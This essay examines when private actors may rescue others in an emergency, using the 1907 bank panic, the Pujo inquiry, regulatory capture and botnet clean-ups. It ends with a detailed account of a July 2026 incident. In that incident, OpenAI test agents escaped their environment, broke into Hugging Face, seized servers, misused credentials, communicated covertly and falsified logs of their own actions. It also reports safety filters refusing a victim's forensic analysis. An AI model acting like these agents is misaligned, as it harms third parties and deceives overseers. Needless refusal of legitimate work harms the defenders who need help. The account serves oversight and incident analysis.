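**Grave harm is near.** People who announce an emergency often gain from the alarm. In October 2026, security companies urged website owners to immediately repair newly announced flaws in the programming language PHP. In *I want my Wednesday back*, Luitjes (2026) accused vendors of AI security products of promoting a fifteen-minute deadline that the danger did not justify. He agreed that owners should repair the flaws as soon as possible and admitted events might prove him wrong. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency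 had been real.

Private rescuers should need good evidence of the danger but not certainty, because waiting for certainty usually means acting too late. The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. If an action does 2 units of harm to other people and would certainly prevent 100, it is worth taking when the chance of the larger harm is above 2 percent. If it does 40 units of harm, the chance must be above 40 percent. Closing a bank therefore requires stronger evidence than a software update, because a needless closure can ruin people and a needless update wastes an afternoon. This calculation doesn't correct for rescuers who profit from raising an alarm, so someone who doesn't profit from it should be able to examine the evidence.

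**No public body can act in time.** Sometimes this is true only because of earlier choices. A legislature may have refused to create such a body, perhaps after lobbying by the same actors who later step in, or nobody may have told officials about the emergency. An actor who has not asked for help cannot justifiably claim that none was available. The Rendon Group and members of the Conficker group recommended an official procedure for alerting the US government because personal contacts were not enough.

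Even so, the people now in danger mostly did not cause those failures, and leaving them to suffer would not repair anything. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards for AI on related grounds. They compare private arrangements with the public ones that exist, since an ideal regulator is not available and democratic accountability often slows decisions. This is a good reply when officials cannot act, but a much weaker one when they have considered acting and decided against it, because a private actor who goes ahead is then overruling them.

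**This actor can prevent the harm.** Buchanan and Keohane call it "duty dumping" to assign a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. Ability alone doesn't give an actor the right to intervene either. Rescuers may also overrate their ability. Researchers at the University of Bonn worked out how to remove the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and presented the method in 2008. Dittrich, Leder and Werner (2010) report in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* that the Bonn team had not tested its removal program on every version of Windows. The team's tool for counting infected machines also picked up other researchers at work in the network, so several capable rescuers acting separately could easily have got in one another's way.

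The reply is that people are justified in acting only if they can help, and that those who can must still meet the argument's other conditions.

**The action imposes no unjustified burden.** Every rescue burdens someone, so this condition depends almost entirely on what counts as "unjustified", which the rescuer usually decides. This problem has no complete solution, but outsiders can fairly easily check whether a gentler action would have worked and whether the rescuer undid the damage it could undo. The Conficker group does reasonably well here, because it promptly restored the legitimate sites it had closed by mistake. It could not have done so if it had wiped their servers.

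**The actor will give up the power and account for it.** When the actor steps in, this is only a promise, and the actor may keep gains after the rescue, as US Steel kept the Tennessee company. The actor can make the promise more credible by setting an end date, keeping records from the start and naming an outsider to review them. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information and somebody able to impose a penalty. They add that an institution can be fully accountable to the wrong people, as they think the World Bank has been to its biggest donors. Similarly, a clearinghouse committee answered to its member banks rather than to their depositors.

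If the rescuer later breaks the promise, the original action may still have been justified by the evidence available at the time. But the rescuer has committed a separate wrong, and people have good reason not to give it the same freedom to act again.

### Saving only some of those in danger

Suppose a private lender has 20, and three sound banks each need 10 to survive. Bank A's failure would cost other people 50, Bank B's 40 and Bank C's 15. The lender saves A and C, because C's owner is an old friend.

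Other people lose 40 instead of the 105 they would have lost with no rescue. If the lender had saved A and B, other people would have lost only 15. If he is spending his own money, it is hard to say that he owed B anything, since nobody has to volunteer as a rescuer. But if he raises money from others or claims to be protecting the whole system, as Morgan did, his choices should follow the purpose he has announced. Buchanan and Keohane use a comparable example, Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund systematically relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

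The lender may also have made B's position worse. If depositors learn that he examined the bank and turned it away, they may run sooner than if he had never appeared. So the limit on harm to others protects rejected applicants as well as bystanders. Lack of time can excuse a rough judgement about which failure would do the most damage, but not favouring a friend.

### Breaking a legal duty in order to save the banks

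Suspending cash payments is harder to defend, because the banks are breaking contracts with the people they say they are protecting. The best defence starts from how much a depositor's legal right to withdraw cash is worth in a panic.

Suppose a bank owes $100 to each of 100 depositors. It has $3,000 in cash and $7,000 in good loans, which would fetch only half that in a hurried sale. If it pays on demand during a run, the first 30 depositors are paid in full and the other 70 share $3,500, or $50 each. If it suspends payment until borrowers repay the loans, everyone eventually receives $100. A depositor who did not know her place in the queue would get $65 on average from the run, so she would probably prefer to wait.

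This shows what depositors might have agreed to, but none of them did. It also depends on the loans being good. If they were worth only $3,500 however long the bank waited, suspension would save nothing. At best it would spread the loss evenly, at $65 each, and at worst it would let a failed bank carry on in secret. The association judges whether the loans are good, and its members gain from the delay.

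The banks also had a legal problem, because legislators and courts had already settled what a bank owes its depositors, and those rules still applied when no official was present. The banks could answer that regulators chose not to close them. The power to close a bank resembles the power to overrule that Schmidt describes, but it is a weak check when regulators would have to close every bank in the city to use it.

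The emergency argument can support a short suspension of cash payments by solvent banks that treat all depositors alike. New York's banks did not meet that standard when they sent cash to banks in the interior while refusing it to individuals.

### Repairing strangers' computers

Suppose a responder has taken control of a network of a million hijacked computers. One command would remove the malicious program from all of them. The owners do not know their machines are infected, and the responder cannot contact them.

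At a 2010 workshop, Dittrich and colleagues set out arguments for and against cleaning up other people's infected computers, without choosing a side. Harm grows the longer a machine stays infected, and many owners could not fix the problem themselves and would be grateful for help. Anti-virus programs also sometimes crash computers, yet they mostly do good. On the other side, they knew of no "good worm" that had been completely good, and an uncoordinated clean-up could crash systems that hospitals use to care for patients. But the Conficker worm had already infected medical equipment, so doing nothing also put patients at risk.

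If the command crashes one machine in 10,000, it will crash 100 of the million. Most of those owners will lose a few hours' work. The responder cannot tell whether one of the 100 machines is in an intensive care ward. The comparison with anti-virus software does not help much, because its users chose to install it.

In September 2023, the security company Sekoia took over an internet address that computers infected with a program called PlugX contacted for instructions, as Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX* recounts. Security Affairs reports about 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries. Sekoia could have sent a removal command itself, but it left the decision to each country's response teams, police and cybersecurity authorities, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection".

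Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* describes how officials logged in to a website that Sekoia had built, looked at the infections and selected which networks to clean. The campaign sent removal commands to 5,539 addresses, a very small number compared with 2.5 million infections, even allowing for several machines sharing one address. Respecting each country's authority seems to have greatly reduced the campaign's reach.

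In the United States, the Justice Department and the FBI obtained nine court warrants starting in August 2024 and deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. The owners learned of this afterwards, through their internet providers. According to The Stack, the FBI said that earlier publicity would have given the hackers a chance to change the program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called warrants of this kind "extremely powerful and potentially dangerous", according to TechTarget, but accepted that removing the malware was beneficial.

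Sekoia was probably right not to act alone. Someone able to intercept the traffic could still have sent commands to the infected machines, but this was an ongoing risk, not an imminent attack. Public bodies could also act, though slowly.

The answer changes if criminals are an hour away from erasing a million disks and no court can act in time. The responder should first try to cut the criminals off from the machines, as the Conficker group did, because that doesn't interfere with the owners' property. If that fails, the emergency argument supports the repair, provided the responder has tested it, tells the owners and the authorities soon afterwards, and accepts liability for any machines the repair breaks.

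### Whether good results make up for missing consent

Schmidt argues that effective government policy can offset weak participation as long as the process is sound. Private rescuers have a harder time justifying their actions by results, because nobody knows the results when they act, and even a reckless repair may happen to crash nothing. It is therefore fairer to judge rescuers by what they could reasonably expect beforehand. Afterwards, somebody still has to estimate what would have happened without the rescue, and much of the evidence tends to come from the rescuer.

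Scharpf's idea of legitimacy based on results also assumes a community with a common interest. New York's depositors in 1907 may have loosely formed such a community, but the owners of infected computers in 170 countries do not.

It also matters why consent is missing. Good results are a reasonable substitute for consent when asking is impractical or would defeat the purpose. Nobody could have polled the depositors of a whole city during a run, and warning the owners of infected computers might have tipped off the criminals. Good results are a poor excuse for a rescuer who could have asked but did not bother, or who expected a refusal. And if consent cancels a claim to damages, as the Roman maxim holds, people who never consented keep theirs, even when the rescue helped far more people than it harmed.

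### Repeated rescues

By 1908 the New York Clearing House had issued loan certificates nine times. In the first panic its members could fairly say that no public lender existed and that nobody had expected to need one. By the ninth, Congress had known about the gap for decades, and the lack of a public lender was a political choice. Legislators may have been content to leave panics to the banks, which would be a weak form of consent. The banks' success may also have reduced the pressure to create anything better.

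The premise is still literally true in the ninth panic, and depositors need help as much as they did in the first, but the rescuer's duty between emergencies changes. Buchanan and Keohane excuse an institution's faults only if it has the will to correct them. A coordinator that expects to act again has time to write down its rules, agree to outside review and help officials prepare. If it has done none of this, it can no longer use surprise as an excuse.

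Correcting the fault need not take long. Sekoia built its website in a week, and more than twenty countries responded to its call. But the existence of a public body disproves the claim that nobody else could act only if that body can do the work. If it needs a month to reach a decision and the panic lasts two weeks, private rescuers can still truthfully say that no public help would have come in time.

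## Capture, self-dealing and the exclusion of outsiders

A private coordinator that acts in one crisis after another tends to become a standing organisation, with members, a committee and rules. The committee decides which firms get help, on what terms, and who may join. Those firms often compete with the committee's members, so even honest members end up ruling on their rivals.

### Capture of public regulators

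Most of the theory about this problem concerns government agencies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, obtain regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government, unlike a firm, can compel people, so an industry with enough political influence can ask it for money, control over who enters the business, measures against competing products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought money was the least useful of these, because new firms would enter the industry to share it. For example, limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

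His main test concerned limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every state had by the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler expected lower limits where the average rail journey was short, and higher ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. The data fitted, and together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

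Stigler believed that the effects of a rule reveal its purpose. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, since almost any rule leaves somebody better off. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute
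- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry worked for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

People who allege capture often skip the last step, which is to prove that the industry's own efforts caused the outcome. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became Attorney General, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission would come to share the railways' outlook. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it contains only a prediction. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not let one new trunk airline start since 1938, does not clearly meet the standard, because nobody has firmly proved that the airlines'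 own efforts caused this.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a safety rule would prevent 100 units of harm at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 70. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents 50 at a cost of 20, the public still gains 30, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If lobbying changes the rule so that it keeps out new firms, prevents only 10 units of harm and costs 40, the public would be better off with no rule. They call that strong capture.

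### How an industry can capture its own body

An industry can capture a body that claims to act for other people too, as bank clearinghouses did in a panic. A few members can also capture a body by steering it against the rest. But an industry cannot capture a body that exists only to serve it. A trade association that lobbies for lower taxes, for example, is doing what its members pay for.

Either way, there has to be some statement of what the body was supposed to do. For public agencies, Carpenter suggests in the magazine ProMarket that the laws Congress has passed can supply it. A private coordinator has no such law, and the nearest substitutes are its constitution and the reasons it gave when it asked others to cooperate. Because a body can write itself a very narrow constitution, it also helps to look at how similar bodies manage elsewhere.

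The requirement of intent also needs adjusting. To capture a public agency, an industry has to lobby it, which leaves traces such as letters and donations. In the industry's own body, the firms that gain may already have the votes and not need to lobby, so the useful evidence is who voted and what they owned.

Complaints about private coordinators tend to mix up four problems that call for different evidence.

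| Problem | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Self-dealing | Someone who took part in a decision gained from it, on better terms than an outsider would have got | Nobody would have acted without the gain |
| Exclusion of rivals | The body refuses firms that meet its safety standards, and similar bodies manage without the rule | The excluded firms really were riskier |
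| Control of information | Knowledge goes to those who belong or pay, not to those who could prevent harm | Wider release would have caused a run or an attack |
| Influence over a later public regulator | The law moves away from the public interest and towards the members, and they worked for the change | Legislators chose a good rule that also suited the members |

CERT/CC's paid early warnings are a case of control of information.

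### The Pujo inquiry and its obstacles

In 1912 the US House of Representatives investigated whether a "money trust" controlled American credit. An eleven-member committee led by Arsène Pujo examined the clearinghouses, the New York Stock Exchange and the ties between the largest banks, and reported its findings in *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913).

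The committee sent questions to about 30,000 banks, and about 12,000 answered, most of them small. Most of the principal national banks in New York, Boston, Philadelphia and St Louis refused. They argued that the law let only the courts and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, inspect them. The House passed a bill to settle the question, but a Senate committee voted seven to six against it. President Taft allowed the Comptroller to hand over what he had on file, a fraction of what Pujo wanted, but refused to have him collect more. The committee therefore never learned who borrowed from the largest banks, and it described its report as intermediate.

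Yet the Comptroller, Lawrence Murray, testified that his examiners exchanged borrowers' names and opinions of their credit with the clearinghouses' own examiners. A private association was getting information from a public official that Congress could not get. The exchange made sense because New York's clearinghouse had a chief examiner with twelve staff, while the Comptroller had two examiners for the national banks in the same area, and Murray himself called federal examinations superficial. But the clearinghouse's examiners worked under a committee of bankers. Pujo's committee found no proof that they passed on what they learned, but still objected to the arrangement because smaller banks had no say in it.

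### Findings on the clearinghouses

There is good evidence of exclusion by New York's clearinghouse association. It admitted no bank with a capital below $1 million, however sound, and just over a quarter of the members could block an applicant that met every condition. A majority could expel a member without appeal. Chicago, a comparable city, managed without a minimum and encouraged small banks to join. Frew of the Corn Exchange Bank, who chaired New York's clearinghouse committee, told the inquiry that he would personally prefer to have every well-managed bank inside.

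Pujo's committee counted Knickerbocker Trust among the companies that relied on a clearing-house member to clear their cheques, and Frew agreed that full membership would have been a safeguard to the public. This supports the historians who say that Knickerbocker was not a member. Accounts of its membership may differ because New York also had non-voting "qualified members", who paid a yearly fee to clear through a full member.

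In October 1907 the clearinghouse committee told the Oriental Bank to stop clearing for two Brooklyn banks. The Oriental's president testified that he had understood the two could stay if each raised its balance at his bank to $500,000. One did so and the other came close. The committee still made him drop both banks, which closed within a day or two.

The most awkward case involved loan certificates. The Mechanics & Traders Bank, which had deposits of about $12 million, obtained $2.1 million of certificates against collateral with a face value of $6.4 million. The ten bankers who ruled on such requests included the president of the Corn Exchange Bank and Frew, then its vice-president. The Corn Exchange had branches near those of Mechanics & Traders in three parts of New York. In January 1908 the clearinghouse committee called in the certificates of Mechanics & Traders and three other banks.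 Newspapers published the notice, depositors ran on the banks, and the banks closed. Mechanics & Traders repaid the association in full within 40 days. Several years later, the Corn Exchange took over at least one of its branches.

Pujo's committee said it did not suspect either man of seeking an advantage. Barton Hepburn, a leading member of the clearinghouse committee who was away at the time, called the notice a mistake. The evidence shows a conflict of interest that the association had done nothing to prevent, but it does not establish self-dealing, because nobody showed that the two men had pressed for the recall or that their bank got the branches cheaply. The case against Morgan over the Tennessee company is stronger, since he pushed the deal through himself.

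Clearinghouses also used their power for purposes unrelated to clearing. Ninety-one of the 242 associations made members charge customers a fixed rate for collecting cheques drawn on banks in other towns, a service the clearinghouse did not provide. New York's association fined a bank $5,000 for a first breach and expelled it for a second. Its manager estimated that members earned $50 million from the service, then cut the figure to $17 million the next day after speaking to the committee's chairman. The bankers said they had been losing money on these cheques, but banks in Philadelphia and several other cities charged nothing, and banks in Boston charged a small fraction of New York's rate.

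Salt Lake City's banks went further when the National Copper Bank refused to accept a rule on the interest that members could pay depositors. The other members doubted that they could expel it, so they resigned and founded a new association with power over interest rates, opening hours and even the price of cheque books. National Copper declined to join and became the only member of the old one. Stigler thought that an industry with many firms would usually need the state to hold prices up. In these cities the threat of losing the daily clearing seems to have had the same effect.

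### Interlocking directorships and the bankers' defence

According to the committee's best-known figures, the partners and directors of five institutions held 341 seats on the boards of 112 companies. The five were Morgan's firm, Baker's First National Bank, Stillman's National City Bank, and the Bankers and Guaranty trust companies, which Morgan's firm controlled.

| Type of company | Companies | Seats | Combined resources or capital ($ million) |
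|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and trust companies | 34 | 118 | 2,679 |
| Insurers | 10 | 30 | 2,293 |
| Transport | 32 | 105 | 11,784 |
| Manufacturing and trade | 24 | 63 | 3,339 |
| Public utilities | 12 | 25 | 2,150 |
| Total | 112 | 341 | 22,245 |

The total of $22 billion is a poor measure of control. The board seats it is based on average about three per company, probably a minority on most boards. The total also adds railway track to bank loans, and presumably counts some wealth twice, because insurers and banks owned railway bonds. The committee accepted that no group could control most of the country's wealth, but said a group did not need that much control to decide which large businesses got credit.

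The testimony about competition is better evidence. Baker could not name any bond or share issue in five years for which he had competed with Morgan's firm. Henry Davison, a Morgan partner, said that issues had grown too large for one house to buy alone. But the committee's list of joint purchases since 1907 included about 90 issues of $5 million or less. Another banker compared the custom of not pursuing one another's customers to the ethics of lawyers and doctors.

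The bankers' main defence was that the power was in good hands. George Reynolds, who ran a large Chicago bank, thought the concentration was a menace but declined to accuse anyone of misusing it. Baker conceded that safety depended very much on the character of the men in charge. When counsel asked whether that was a comfortable position for a great country, he answered, "Not entirely." Morgan (1912) conceded less in *Testimony of J.P. Morgan on the Money Trust Investigation*, and the committee's report treats his evidence as contradicting these admissions.

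The committee found a "community of interest" among a few financiers, held together by shareholdings, shared directors and joint deals, but no money trust in the sense of a definite agreement to control credit. It recommended that national banks belong only to incorporated clearinghouses, so that courts could review refusals of membership and expulsions. Nearly all the bankers it asked agreed that clearinghouses should be incorporated, a few with conditions.

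In January 1914 Morgan's son and four of his partners gave up thirty directorships. The newspaper report *Morgan Ahead of Legislation* reported that five of the committee's recommendations were taking effect before any law required them. Publicity probably helped bring about these changes, but so did the prospect of a law.

### Influence over the public regulator that comes later

A private body may also shape the public body that replaces or supervises it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that even rules that improve safety can favour large firms. His examples include American requirements for testing medicines and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, whose costs drove out many smaller banks.

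If complying with a rule costs every firm $5 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with $5 billion in revenue and 25 percent for one with $20 million. A large firm that already does the work voluntarily would pay almost nothing extra if the law copied its practice, so it has a reason to recommend that practice to legislators. The practice may still be a good one. Carpenter and Moss discuss the safety standard for cotton dust in American textile mills, which large firms stopped asking to change once they had complied with it. The economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

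Industry can also push for weaker rules or weaker enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this has been the more common worry in recent decades. An industry body that advises a new regulator might push for barriers to entry or for weaker rules, so looking only for barriers is not enough. Reiss (2012) adds that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. A fair test would be to compare a regulator's drafts from before and after it consulted the industry body, and see who the changes left worse off.

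### Safeguards against capture

The Pujo evidence most strongly supports compulsory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure failed with the largest banks, which mattered most. Nearly everything the committee learned about the Oriental and the Mechanics & Traders came from witnesses it could summon and put under oath.

There is a reasonable case for keeping competitors out of decisions about a particular firm, and for letting that firm appeal to someone outside. The evidence shows what happened without these safeguards, but not that they would have saved the Brooklyn banks, which closed before any court could have heard an appeal. An appeal would have helped the banks affected by the recall in January 1908 more, because the panic was over and the committee could have waited.

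Published standards for admission look sensible too, and Chicago's example suggests that a clearinghouse could be more open than New York's. But nobody has shown from this evidence that this openness helped Chicago's small banks.

*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that whether an institution faces rivals matters more than whether it is public or private. Competition is harder to arrange for a body whose value comes from everyone using it. Banks in Salt Lake City were free to start a competing clearinghouse, and the majority used that freedom to isolate the one bank that disagreed with them.

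The evidence for all of this is limited and lopsided. Pujo's committee was looking for abuses and did not count clearinghouses' fair decisions. The studies that Carpenter and Moss collected found no agency where capture was close to complete, but they mostly examined American public agencies, which were constrained by statutes, courts and legislators.

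## A developer responds to its own incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Morgan and the New York Clearing House mostly dealt with panics that had started outside their own offices. When an AI developer's own models do the damage, the developer has to lead the response because it controls the machines and holds most of the evidence, but its conduct is also what outsiders most need to examine.

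In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The incident fell short of a systemic crisis. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets or with the software packages it publishes. Altered versions could have harmed everyone who downloaded them.

### From the break-in to the public statement

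Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the route the intruder used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its staff could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. Most of the other dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

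| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's models first get into Hugging Face's internal systems | 0 |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | 6 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to stop the tests | 8 |
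| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly | 10 |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model and its relatives | 12–18 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first break-in. The company took one more day to work out that its models were responsible and another to say so publicly. It was slow to notice the incident, but it admitted responsibility promptly, though the full account took a further 36 days.

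The alert was partly luck. It concerned OpenAI's internal systems, which the models were also attacking. If the models had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken much longer to notice that they had attacked someone else's.

The two companies discovered the link between their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own clean-up, and it told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI deserves some credit for going public the next day, but Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI's involvement would probably have become known anyway.

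The sources disagree about some of these dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. The difference hardly matters, since on either date OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

The shutdown is harder to date. According to the technical report, staff had shut down all work on the model's family by 23 July, but OpenAI did not stop training and running the main model until 25 July. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the model. The next day staff found and shut down another version from the same family. The announcement may have been accurate about the model itself, but OpenAI did not yet know where every version in the family was running.

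The intervals in the table start on 11 July, but they could start earlier. By 9 July the models were using someone's account on another company's storage service and had entered a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. In May, other OpenAI models had used Hugging Face users' credentials without permission, though OpenAI regards that incident as unrelated. Counting from 9 July would add two days to each interval, and counting from May would add about two months.

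### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the models earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent (a model working on its own through a long task) exchanging messages with others through an unapproved channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the same series of tests that later led to the break-in, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an internal service had collapsed under the agents' activity, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. They removed the agents' access, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

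The people who led the response on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen in May. One part of OpenAI knew that agents were communicating, and another knew that they had seized a server. Either fact alone might have looked minor, and OpenAI treated the seizure as an ordinary security fault.

OpenAI described these lapses in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it more frankly wrote "should". OpenAI also calculated in the summary that the monitoring it now uses, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, it had such monitoring on many training runs but not on these tests.

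### Who made the decisions

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it mobilised teams from across the company, which reported regularly to its executives. It relied on outside lawyers and hired experts to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because this can keep the investigators' work confidential in a later lawsuit. OpenAI did not give that as its reason, and CrowdStrike's job included checking OpenAI's main findings. But an expert who assists a company's lawyers is in a poor position to criticise the company publicly.

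Two committees reviewed the work. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI describes the committee's oversight as independent. OpenAI regularly briefed this second committee on the new controls and their effects, but OpenAI's statements do not make clear which decisions, if any, needed the committee's consent.

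Who could stop a test had mattered a good deal on 27 June, and OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can halt a run, who approves restarting it and who notifies other companies. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default when responders are unsure, which seems sensible, but it depends on how OpenAI ranks an alert. Staff who thought the June alarm unimportant might have ranked it too low for the rule to apply.

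OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The pause delayed the company's work and cost it money, so it was more than a gesture. But OpenAI set the terms of the pause and could decide when the models were safe enough to resume training.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies by 16 July, a normal response to an attack by an unknown criminal. Within five days, the source turned out to be a test run by OpenAI, where no one had intended the break-in. Laws against computer intrusion generally depend on intent, so a police report was probably a poor fit for the event.

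### Telling the other companies

The models had also affected companies other than Hugging Face. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its models had used four accounts on four services during the incident, two of them only to read information, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners, but the accounts belonged to the services' customers, who presumably had to wait for the services to tell them.

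Modal confirmed that the intruders had not compromised its platform. The technical report does not name the company whose storage service the models used, calling it "Organization 1", and concludes that the harm there was limited to one user's account.

OpenAI followed the ordinary procedure for reporting software flaws with JFrog, which makes the program that the agents had exploited inside OpenAI's network. It reported the first flaw on 6 July, before the break-in, reported the others as it found them, and helped JFrog test the repairs. This part of the response resembles the coordinated disclosure that CERT/CC organises, except that OpenAI's own models had found the flaws by exploiting them.

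### The outside review and its terms

OpenAI also invited a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, starting on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the review in unusual detail.

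- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the May warning and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.
- The reviewers agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation, its planned remedies, the extent of the damage or how training had produced the behaviour.
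- They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed them 30 verbatim passages of the models' reasoning, where their private report had more than 100.
- They could ask for data but not fetch it themselves, and they could not run the main model.

METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The published review gives this some support because it includes findings unfavorable to OpenAI's models. For example, according to the review, agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and around 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications.

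The word "independent" in the title is still too strong. A reviewer who needs the company's permission for each dataset and hopes to be invited back has reasons to be tactful. METR wrote that it knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this influenced its judgement while drafting and editing, though it stood by its substantive conclusions.

The review's scope was a bigger limitation than the editing. The review covered what the models did, but not whether staff should have stopped them in June or whether the company reacted fast enough in July. On those questions the public has only OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signs. Unlike Pujo's committee, METR could not put anyone under oath.

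Another weakness in the evidence was that the reviewers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They did so because they had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words long. They caught the model making errors and judging the agents in the records too charitably. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

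According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The July review met neither condition. OpenAI's reason was that it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the model. That was prudent while nobody understood what the model might do, but OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so it could probably have arranged a supervised test later.

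### Criticism of thin disclosure

On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that by the next day AI executives were demanding more detail. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company would publish a technical report once its review was complete, but gave no date. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original statement. Fortune (2026) described significant pressure on OpenAI to explain itself from security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry.

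OpenAI's defence was that it needed time to get the facts right, and the record partly supports this. Its statement of 21 July called the main model "pre-release", but a week later it explained that it had never intended to release the model. METR's reviewers started with about 285 records and revised their findings considerably as OpenAI gave them more data. A full account in July would have contained mistakes. The 36 days OpenAI took is also shorter than CERT/CC's 45-day default, although that default allows time to repair a flaw, and OpenAI was explaining its own conduct.

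The defence is weaker for facts that OpenAI knew early and could have stated in a sentence. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that this was six days after the intrusion had ended. It also left out the 5 July incident, in which responders had found the agents in control of an internal server. Unlike withholding technical details, which protected companies that still had flaws to repair, withholding the dates of its own missed warnings protected only OpenAI, whatever its motive.

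That summer's incidents were probably not a publicity stunt, since they led OpenAI to delay its own largest training run. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether the incidents were meant to show off powerful new products.

### Why hosted models refused to help the victim

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, which run on the providers' computers and are reached over the internet, but the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one preparing it.

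Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the company ran the model on its own machines, the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before an emergency.

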